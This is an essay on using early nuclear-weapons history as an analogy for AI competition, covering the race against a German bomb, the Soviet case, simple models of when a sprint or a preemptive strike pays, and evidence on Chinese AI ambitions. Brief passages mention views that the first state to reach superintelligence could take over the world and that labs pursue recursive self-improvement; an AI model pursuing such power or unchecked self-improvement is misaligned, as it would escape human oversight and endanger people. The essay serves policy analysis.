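# Nuclear history as an analogy for leadership in AI: the German and Soviet cases

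## The nuclear comparison and the terms it uses

People who argue about competition in artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from the early history of nuclear weapons, mostly from two contests. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain worked to build an atomic bomb, largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. After the war, only the United States had the bomb until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, and the two countries then lived for decades with the ability to destroy each other. Officials and scholars mostly look to this history for a sense of how much being ahead in AI is worth, and for how long.

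The comparison is common at the top of the American government. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes it in its first key recommendation, that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime programme that produced the American atomic bomb, to race to artificial general intelligence. Congress set up the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. The specific steps it proposes are multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating", which gives a project top priority for materials.

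Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, took up the phrase in February 2025. His department runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the wartime bomb, he told reporters that it would be "equally harrowing if we end up second and behind in AI" (Los Alamos Daily Post, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*). Later that week at Oak Ridge, which had enriched uranium for the bomb, he called it "critical, just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race" (WPLN, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, joined him for the Oak Ridge visit and put out a statement alongside his (U.S. Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025).

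President Donald Trump has also used the comparison. His November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI-assisted science, calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). His best-known line on the subject does not mention the bomb. In September 2026, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, a reporter asked Trump whether it should. He answered that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). This answer still shares Wright's premise that there is a finish line and that the first country to cross it gets the prize.

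### Three comparisons under one name

The relevant nuclear history takes up seventeen years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Discovery of nuclear fission |
| August 1939 | Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about uranium bombs |
| August 1942 | Start of the Manhattan Project |
| May 1945 | German surrender |
| 16 July 1945 | First atomic test, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | Atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
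| June 1946 | American proposal for international control (the Baruch Plan) |
| 29 August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1 November 1952 | First American test of a full hydrogen device |
| 12 August 1953 | First Soviet test of a bomb with some hydrogen fuel |
| 22 November 1955 | First Soviet test of a full, two-stage hydrogen bomb |

"AI is like the bomb" can refer to at least three periods in this history, and people often switch between them. Wright means the race for the first bomb, which ended in July 1945. Others mean the four years of American monopoly that followed, when the question was what a country could do with a weapon nobody else had. Still others mean the later stalemate, when neither superpower could attack the other and expect to survive. The best-known image of the stalemate, two scorpions in a bottle, came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1953. Kluth applies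 it to the United States and China in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. People who want treaties also use the stalemate as their model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls nuclear weapons policy "a satisfactory template" for limits on military AI.

The German and Soviet cases can lead to opposite advice. Suppose a government is a year ahead of its rival in some dangerous AI capability and has to decide whether to open talks on mutual limits. If it reasons from the race against Germany for the first bomb, it should refuse, because nobody in Washington in 1943 would have paused the Manhattan Project to negotiate with Berlin.

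The years of the American nuclear monopoly suggest that a leading country can seek an agreement but will probably fail while it is ahead. The Baruch Plan would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the refusal to Moscow's belief that the plan was an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If they are right, a lead gets in the way of an agreement because the country behind will not sign until it has caught up.

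Someone who compares AI to the nuclear stalemate will say that the government should open talks now. Kluth, for example, wants Washington and Beijing to slow down together and verify that the other is doing the same. He also doubts that AI is as stable as the Cold War became, and prefers the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to light a match, but either can raise the risk of an accident. The lessons of the stalemate comparison therefore depend largely on whether it refers to the stability the Cold War eventually reached or to this more dangerous standoff.

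Some nuclear history supports each piece of this advice. People disagree about which years of that history AI resembles, and speakers who invoke the bomb rarely argue for the years they choose.

### Leads, monopolies and second strikes

A lead is the time by which one side reaches a capability before its rival, so its length depends on which capability is meant. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years and six weeks before the Soviet Union. Its lead in hydrogen weapons was three years if the threshold is a full two-stage design, and about nine months if the Soviet test of August 1953 counts. A monopoly is the period in which only one side has the capability, as the United States did with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

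With AI, the capability in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. The Commission conflated the two in its definition of AGI, which begins with systems "as good as or better than" humans and ends with systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence. A country could be well ahead in developing AGI without having any particular advantage in developing superintelligence.

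Official usage has become more confusing since September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reprints the legal definition, which covers any system that makes predictions or recommendations toward goals that people set, whereas "superintelligence" in the technical sense means something very different.

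The arrival of AGI is also harder to date than that of the atomic bomb. Everyone at the New Mexico test site could see that the device had exploded, but AGI has no such moment. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think it has already arrived, while many others expect it within a decade. If people cannot agree on whether anyone has reached AGI, they will not agree on who reached it first or by how many months.

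The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A monopoly may or may not provide one. Rendall and colleagues report that some writers believe the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. This belief is why a lead of even a few months seems so valuable. A country that expected only better software and faster growth would have much less reason to take risks to be first.

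The remaining terms describe the stalemate. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm greater than the gain expected from it. A country can deter a nuclear attack only if enough of its weapons would survive the attack to hit back. Strategists call these weapons a second-strike force. When both sides have one, each can destroy the other even after being attacked first, a condition called mutual vulnerability or mutual assured destruction (MAD).

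Why a second-strike force matters so much is easiest to see in a small calculation from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Let $\pi$ be the probability that a surprise attack wipes out the enemy's arsenal, $V$ the value of winning that way, $D$ the damage if the enemy hits back, and $I$ the cost of mounting the attack. Assume that a country which waits stays safe. Then the attacker breaks even when

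$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I = 0,$$

so an attack pays only if the prize is worth more than

$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

With made-up values of $D = 100$ and $I = 1$, any prize worth more than about 12 justifies an attack that has a 90% chance of success. At a 10% chance, the prize would have to be worth 910, far more than the damage at stake. As the enemy's second-strike force becomes more secure, the chance of success $\pi$ falls toward zero and the required prize grows without limit. A more destructive war (a larger $D$) also raises the required prize, so more destructive weapons can keep the peace.

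### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy starts with two things that share some features. One is known to have a further feature, and the arguer infers that the other has it too. In Wright's case, the shared features are a powerful new technology, obvious military importance and a rival great power working on it. The inferred feature is that coming second would be a disaster.

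The strength of the inference from nuclear weapons to AI depends on whether the two share the features that mattered in the nuclear case. It is not enough that both technologies are new and important. Coming second to Nazi Germany was a frightening prospect because Germany could have used the bomb on countries that could not respond in kind. The relevant question for AI is therefore whether the first country to build some advanced system could do anything similar before its rivals caught up.

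AI and nuclear weapons differ in many ways, but a difference counts against the analogy only if it bears on the feature that the arguer wants to infer. For example, uranium is radioactive and computer chips are not. This has no bearing on whether being first is an advantage, but it matters a great deal for whether inspectors could enforce a treaty, since hidden chips give off no radiation to detect. According to Hatz, Sastry and colleagues concede this limit in their own proposal to control AI through its hardware.

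Some differences between nuclear weapons and AI make the conclusion stronger. Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the authority of company heads to release powerful AI models. Many people think that one person should not have sole authority over a nuclear launch, and she extends the worry to AI releases. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while a chief executive answers to investors. If the president's power is a concern despite those checks, a chief executive's power is a bigger concern because it lacks them.

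The calculation about surprise attack shows a difference in the opposite direction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that fear of catastrophe, which restrained the nuclear powers, would not restrain states racing to AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds back avoids the war. In the paper's model of an AGI race, the country that moves first faces no threat of retaliation, and holding back does not lower the odds of a global disaster, so the size of the disaster, $D$, does not affect the incentive to press on. This strong result depends on the strong assumption that restraint leaves those odds unchanged. If one state's restraint made its rival more willing to wait, holding back would lower the odds, and $D$ would matter again.

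Any argument from the history of the atomic bomb rests on a single case. Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe on this point, and Ord on the related point that nobody can rerun the 1940s to see which features of the story made the difference.

### What scholars have used the comparison for

Hatz's review is the most systematic account of how researchers use the comparison. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms with "artificial intelligence", and followed up reference lists. She included 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works on extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

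She sorts them into four problem areas. Research on the early development of a transformative technology is mostly about the years around 1945. Grace, for instance, studied the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret and found that they had limited or ambiguous success. Researchers in international security draw on strategic theory, for example in the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Those who study international institutions often discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency and usually conclude that it should not be copied directly. The newest area is domestic safety regulation, where Wasil and colleagues propose that AI developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as nuclear regulators already require.

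Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly. It gives researchers a developed vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, which helps them describe precisely how AI departs from the nuclear case. They can also use it to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Finally, the comparison makes radical ideas easier to discuss. Governments in the 1940s seriously considered giving up the bomb to an international body, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as naive.

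This seems right as far as it goes, but her selection rules somewhat favour it. An author who thinks the comparison is a mistake has little reason to work through a nuclear case and draw recommendations from it, and several of the sharpest critics she cites appear in her introduction, where they object to the approach. More importantly, most of the uses she defends differ from the way officials use the bomb. A historian can learn from the Baruch Plan whether or not AI resembles uranium, but the Commission and Wright need AI to resemble the bomb at least in leaving the country that develops it second at the mercy of the country that developed it first.

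## The race against a German bomb

In the first half of 1942, Germany decided against a crash programme for an atomic bomb. The American programme began in earnest that September and reached its full size only in 1944. So for most of the wartime race, the United States was competing with a country that had already dropped out. How much this should worry someone who wants to race for AGI depends on what the Americans could have known and what they did as they found out.

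### From Einstein's letter to a crash programme

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told almost nobody, because he could see its military uses. After German chemists discovered fission in December 1938, the idea was much easier to think of. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts three more physicists who came up with it within about a week of each other. By the end of April 1939, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project began immediately afterwards. In August, Szilard got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs and that physicists in Berlin were already working on it.

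Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a committee, but the government spent only about $15 million over the next three years. The push came from Britain, where the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in early 1940 that a bomb needed only a pound or two of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. A French estimate from 1939 had been in tonnes. Frisch and Peierls's figure was too low (the Hiroshima bomb used 64 kg of enriched uranium), but it made building a bomb during the war seem feasible. A British committee known as MAUD worked out the details by July 1941 and sent its report to Washington, where the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. This went unnoticed until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, discovered it on a visit and alerted influential Americans.

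MAUD put the cost of a uranium plant at $20 million. According to Ord, the American plants cost more than forty times that. Underestimating the cost makes a race look closer than it is, because anyone who thinks a bomb is cheap will also think the enemy can afford one.

The sprint began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took over the Manhattan Project and it received top priority for materials. Over the next three years the government spent more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. The total came to $1.83 billion. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of American GDP, a share that would be more than $100 billion a year today, and employment peaked that June at a little over 125,000 people. The whole programme cost as much as nine days of the war, which made it fairly cheap by wartime standards.

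The German project had started earlier and stayed small. After war broke out, the Army's weapons office took over a group of physicists and chemists, nicknamed the Uranium Club, whose leading scientist was Werner Heisenberg. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, an order was issued to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war, and the Army soon gave the project back to a civilian research council. In June 1942 the scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. The introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, in GHDI's online archive of German historical documents, treats this meeting as the end of the bomb project, although work on a reactor continued.

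In the same month the American physicist Arthur Compton warned his superiors that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. He had no intelligence reports and was assuming that the Germans knew whatever he knew.

### Why Germany did not build a bomb

Historians agree that the Nazi state never attempted anything like the Manhattan Project, but disagree about why and about whether its scientists wanted to.

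Resources and timing explain much of Germany's failure to build a bomb. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) estimate what a German bomb would have required, using the actual costs, labour and schedules of the Manhattan Project. They rule out a uranium bomb because the American enrichment complex at Oak Ridge ended up consuming close to 1% of US electricity, and Germany generated less than a third as much electricity as the United States. Plutonium, which a reactor makes from ordinary uranium, was a cheaper route. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had launched an all-out project by about mid-1940, though they consider success very unlikely even then. But Germany had just beaten France at that point, and its leaders saw no need for a new weapon. By the time they did, armaments minister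 Albert Speer preferred the V-2 rocket, which received about 2 billion marks, compared with an estimated 10 million for the wartime nuclear programme.

Another explanation is scientific error, and the main evidence for it comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where the British held ten German scientists from July 1945 and recorded them with hidden microphones. On the evening of 6 August the scientists heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. At first they thought it was a bluff. Later that night Heisenberg tried to explain to Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. He reasoned that splitting a large enough number of atoms would take about 80 rounds of fission, and that a neutron travels about 6 cm between rounds in a random direction. A random walk of 80 such steps covers a distance of roughly

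$$6\ \text{cm} \times \sqrt{80} \approx 54\ \text{cm},$$

and he took this as the radius of the bomb. He put the weight at about a ton. In 1995 Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, pointed out that a sphere of this size would weigh 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could lift, and that the method was wrong anyway. A bomb only has to be large enough for neutrons to multiply faster than they escape through the surface.

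Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, concludes from the same recordings that Heisenberg had not worked on a bomb during the war, since he did not know how to calculate this critical mass. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, is more cautious. He attributes much of the confusion at Farm Hall to how little detail the BBC reports gave and to the scientists' desperate wish to believe that they had not fallen so far behind. Both could be right. Heisenberg presented a much better calculation to his colleagues eight days later, which suggests he could have done one during the war if he had needed to. If so, his mistake was mostly a symptom of the project's low priority. Popp and colleagues similarly argue that nobody in Germany wrote an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls paper or was asked to by those in charge.

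The most controversial explanation for the German failure is that the physicists were reluctant to build a bomb. At Farm Hall the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told the others they had failed because "all the physicists didn’t want to do it, on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe this but was thankful they had not succeeded. Erich Bagge, who was also held there, later called the claim absurd as a description of the group. Bernstein and Cassidy also reject it. Their best evidence is that Weizsäcker himself suggested a possible bomb material to the Army in 1940. The physicist Klaus Gottstein defends a weaker version, in which Heisenberg avoided working out the critical mass and was relieved when the 1942 decision spared him a moral choice.

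The testimony is hard to use because the scientists had a strong motive to adopt this story once they knew about Hiroshima. For example, Max von Laue, a detainee who had done no uranium work, told his son in a letter of 7 August 1945, quoted by Walker, that basically none of them had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon. In 1959 Laue described how the group had put together its version over meals, with Weizsäcker in the lead, and added that he had not heard anyone mention an ethical point of view.

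Heisenberg made a less flattering but probably more informative remark that same evening. He said that they would not have had the "moral courage" in the spring of 1942 to ask the government for 120,000 men. Bagge thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, the physicists would have been executed. Physicists facing that risk had good reason to promise only a modest reactor, whatever they thought of the regime. *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (Reed, 2025), a review of Walker's book, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources together. This explanation seems about right, with reluctance playing at most a small part.

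The dispute also matters for what the Allies could have found out. They could use spies and reconnaissance aircraft to check for enormous factories, but they could not easily detect that a physicist had never done a calculation or was secretly relieved.

### What the Allies knew

The Allies did little spying on the German programme. Ord finds this puzzling, since fear of that programme was a main motive for their own and they went to great lengths to sabotage the Norwegian plant that supplied it with heavy water. Secrecy is part of the explanation. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept military intelligence officers from learning anything about atomic energy, so they could not judge what Germany was doing with it. Without information, the Americans assumed the worst, imagining that the best German scientists had the whole of German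 industry behind them and were perhaps two years ahead.

Some good evidence about the German programme was available in libraries. German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls read these journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion from a book that Heisenberg published on cosmic rays, as Popp and colleagues report. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, was less sure in March 1944. He had seen a German paper that suggested the Germans did not know a point central to the American programme, but he warned that they might be pretending. The Soviets had worked out in 1940 that the Americans were doing something secret, because prominent American physicists had stopped publishing.

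By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb programme. Its officers could follow Heisenberg's movements fairly easily and saw no sign of construction on the necessary scale. Groves would not rely on this conclusion. He wrote to the British in January 1944 that someone would first have to explain away the reports of German uranium stocks and the early interest of German scientists. Other officials were changing their minds. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressional leaders that the United States was probably in a race with Germany. In June, the month the project's workforce peaked, he described the race to some of the same men in the past tense.

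Groves had meanwhile set up his own intelligence mission, Alsos, which followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany to question scientists and search their laboratories. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. Groves still had doubts. In April 1945, weeks before Germany surrendered, he finally told the Army chief of staff that the danger seemed to be over, after his men had found some 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt.

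One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project over this news. A Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, he had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. The *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he wrote in 1985, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was recalling this four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words. In a passage included in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*, he said he stayed for several more months because he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve with a cover story about his wife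 in Poland.

### When a sprint makes sense

The argument that led to the Manhattan Project has four premises: a hostile state can build the weapon, it is trying to, it would succeed first if its opponents did not hurry, and that would be catastrophic. The usual argument for an AI sprint has the same form, with AGI or superintelligence as the weapon and China as the hostile state.

In 1939 nobody knew whether a bomb was practical, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought building one would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. By 1942 the Americans had good reason to believe that they could build a bomb, and they assumed that Germany could too. If Popp and colleagues are right, it was already too late for Germany to finish one during the war, but the Americans couldn't have known this without knowing how big the job was, and they were still finding out. By 1944 they knew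 how big it was. A German plant like the one at Oak Ridge would have been very hard to build under Allied bombing and nearly impossible to hide.

The second premise was partly true in 1939, when Germany had a secret research project and the United States had nothing comparable. It became false around mid-1942, just as American fears peaked. There was decent evidence against it by the end of 1943 and strong evidence by November 1944.

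The third premise depended on the length of the war as well as on the Americans, because a bomb could help Germany only if it was ready before Germany lost. In 1942 this looked quite possible. By late 1944 the German scientists still had no working reactor and only months left, and defeat then made their slow programme harmless. AI competition has no equivalent deadline, so a country that is three years behind may still reach the same point three years later.

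Few people on the Allied side doubted the fourth premise at any date, whatever a German bomb would really have achieved.

These premises can be combined into a simple rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the rival is building the weapon, $q$ the probability that it would win if unopposed, $L$ the loss if it wins, and $C$ the cost of a sprint, including any danger that the sprint adds. Then a sprint is worthwhile if

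$$p \times q \times L > C.$$

Here are made-up but not unreasonable numbers for two dates, with the loss from a German victory in the race set at 100.

| | Mid-1942 | December 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ (Germany is building a bomb) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $q$ (Germany wins if unopposed) | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| Expected loss, $p \times q \times L$ | 20 | 0.1 |
| $C$ (cost and danger from then on) | 5 | 2 |
| Does the rule favour a sprint? | Yes | No |

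The cost is lower in December 1944 because most of the money had already been spent and only future spending counts. The expected loss has fallen much further, by a factor of 200, and no plausible change to the numbers would make the German threat alone a reason to continue. The 1942 result is also fairly robust. If the chance that Germany was building a bomb were 15%, the expected loss would be 6, still more than the cost.

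The result for 1942 is much more sensitive to $C$. The value of 5 is meant to cover money, labour and some risk of accidents (a few physicists worried about igniting the atmosphere). It leaves out the possibility that the sprint would start a nuclear arms race that might otherwise have come later or been milder. If that possibility raises $C$ to 30, sprinting was not justified even in 1942. The size of $C$ is probably the main crux for AI as well, since supporters and opponents of a sprint often disagree more about how dangerous the sprint itself would be than about China.

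The rule also assumes that a sprint removes the threat completely. But by Compton's dates, Germany would have had the bomb a year before the Americans even with a sprint. The benefit would then have been the one Rotblat had in mind, being able to retaliate soon afterwards. More generally, if the rival has a probability $r$ of winning despite the sprint, the left-hand side becomes $p(q-r)L$.

Finally, the rule gives a value for intelligence. Suppose a spy could have settled in mid-1942 whether Germany was building a bomb. If it wasn't, the Americans could have avoided the whole cost of the sprint, so the answer was worth $(1-p)C$, or 2.5 with these numbers, which is half the cost of the sprint. On this estimate, the Allies spent far too little on intelligence about the German bomb program.

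### Was the race a mistake?

In hindsight, nobody was racing the United States to a wartime bomb. Germany had stopped trying, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a programme that could have finished during the war. The critics therefore argue that the scientists who lobbied for the sprint did not protect anyone from a German bomb, and that their work mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Walker agrees with much of this. He thinks there would have been no American bomb in the summer of 1945, and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards, without the threat of a German bomb.

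No one knows how much later the United States would have built the bomb if it had not feared a German one. Spending 0.4% of GDP on an unproven weapon would have been hard to justify in peacetime, so a delay of up to a decade is conceivable. After a decade's delay, Stalin would have been dead, and international control might have had a better chance. The outcome could also have been worse, for example if the Soviets had been first to try. Einstein later called signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, though he also said that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification.

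A similar mistake followed within fifteen years. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead between continents. A month later the Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence agencies expected them to have hundreds by the early 1960s. That many might have destroyed the American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate, so the government rushed to build missiles of its own.

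This "missile gap" did not exist. By 1961 better intelligence had cut the estimate of Soviet missiles to a handful. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who had worked on the problem with great urgency, remembered the figure as four, against about forty American missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg realised that the new estimate also undermined the assumption that the Soviets were bent on world conquest, because they had passed up their one real chance to build a force that could disarm the United States. The American build-up still continued, reaching more than a thousand land-based missiles by 1967.

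In both cases, the evidence that a rival was sprinting consisted mostly of what the rival was capable of doing. Talented people who believed they were averting a disaster pushed for a sprint, and secrecy made it harder to correct them. The estimate that ended the belief in a missile gap was classified above Top Secret, and Rotblat could not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. An AI sprint based on secret assessments of China would carry the same risk.

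Still, these two cases were chosen because the fear turned out to be false, so they cannot show how often such fears are false. Estimates of a rival's strength were too high in the missile gap, but they can also be too low. Many American officials thought that the Soviet Union would need far longer than it did to build its first atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949.

### Insurance, and what it leaves unexplained

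The natural defence of the Manhattan Project is that it was insurance, and buying insurance is not a mistake just because the house never burns down. In 1942 Germany had excellent physicists, a secret uranium project, captured uranium ore from Belgium and control of the world's main heavy-water plant. American and German reactor experiments were also at a similar stage. Popp and colleagues note that both sides first measured a growing number of neutrons around the middle of that year. For nine days' worth of war spending, the United States could make sure that Hitler would not be the only one with the bomb. Given what people knew, this was a reasonable decision, at least on a narrow view of the sprint's possible downsides.

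This explanation fits 1944 and 1945 much less well, because people normally stop paying for insurance once the risk has gone. The Manhattan Project spent about half of its total budget in 1944, as the German threat was steadily disappearing, and continued through Germany's surrender to the test in New Mexico ten weeks later.

Part of the reason is that the bomb had acquired other purposes. Roosevelt's science adviser, Vannevar Bush, had discussed using it against Japan with him as early as June 1943. By the end of 1944 finishing the bomb would cost relatively little, and it might shorten the Pacific war. This argument is coherent, but it differs from the case for racing Germany. It supports building a weapon to use on a country that could not reply in kind, and many of the scientists had joined the project to prevent that from happening to the Allies. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 others at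 the project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had heard the surrender terms and had a chance to accept them, but Truman never saw the petition.

The other reasons have little to do with strategy. When Rotblat asked his colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some feared for their careers. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project had become too large to stop. Szilard recalled James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord rightly calls this a terrible reason to drop a bomb, but any large sprint will lead some people to think this way.

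Someone who proposes an AI sprint as insurance should therefore be able to say what evidence would end it. Groves required near proof that Germany had no bomb, and he eventually got it because Allied troops were occupying the country and removing its uranium. A government that starts an AI sprint out of fear of China will never get evidence like that, so it will not stop if it holds to the same standard.

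## Whether a rival is racing for superintelligence

The case for an AI sprint depends on China trying to reach superintelligence first, just as the case for the Manhattan Project depended on Germany trying to build a bomb. In 1942 only a government could attempt to build a bomb, but in 2026 the Chinese state or a handful of Chinese companies could be racing for superintelligence. Several of the companies want AGI and have models close to the best in the world, but the government mostly seems to want AI in the country's factories and offices.

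### What the Chinese government has planned

China's fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets out the country's economic priorities and was passed by the legislature in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and reads the word "explore" as a sign that Beijing is not yet convinced. An online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, points out that the clause takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages. The clause may not refer to AGI at all. A commenter on that post argues that the Chinese term has been in use since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose" AI, which need not match people at every task.

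Most of the plan's AI content concerns adoption. It builds on the "AI+" initiative, a policy of using AI in manufacturing, scientific research and other industries, and *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that many of its phrases repeat the initiative's August 2025 document almost word for word. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing is prioritizing broad deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. A commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026), calls the government's tone "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the world's 28 smartest language models.

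Later documents are even more cautious. In October 2026 the Communist Party and the cabinet warned officials against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into new technology, and said they would hold them accountable for major losses (The Standard, *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*). A month later the cabinet asked for a careful approach to AI in labour-intensive industries, to protect jobs (Rai, 2026, *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*). These would be odd instructions from a government racing for superintelligence, which would accept waste and disruption for the sake of speed.

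Matching the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost China roughly $80 billion a year, and China has announced no AGI programme near that scale in its Five-Year Plan. Officials value China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) in 2025, but that figure covers the whole sector, so it doesn't show how much effort is going into AGI.

Chinese officials ask for cooperation on the international governance of AI. In July 2026 the government issued an action plan on AI cooperation covering eight areas, from computing power to ethics (People's Daily's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026)). In September Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for work on safety,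 while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they did agree that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

This is fairly weak evidence about intentions, because a country that is behind has reasons to call for cooperation whatever it is planning. Officials' writing for a domestic audience is probably more informative. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative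 outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down, and neither do the official statements above.

### What the laboratories want

The companies are more ambitious. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about Chinese aims. One of them, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, noted that DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI and Moonshot AI's is "AGI and globalization". Chorzempa called himself an outlier for taking such aims so seriously, but the evidence increasingly supports him. A leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, committed to building AGI. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better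 AI systems, "a very plain idea".

jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they are racing for something less than the American debate assumes. This is only partly reassuring, since recursive self-improvement is the main route by which people expect AGI to turn into superintelligence, and a company could start down it without having the destination in mind.

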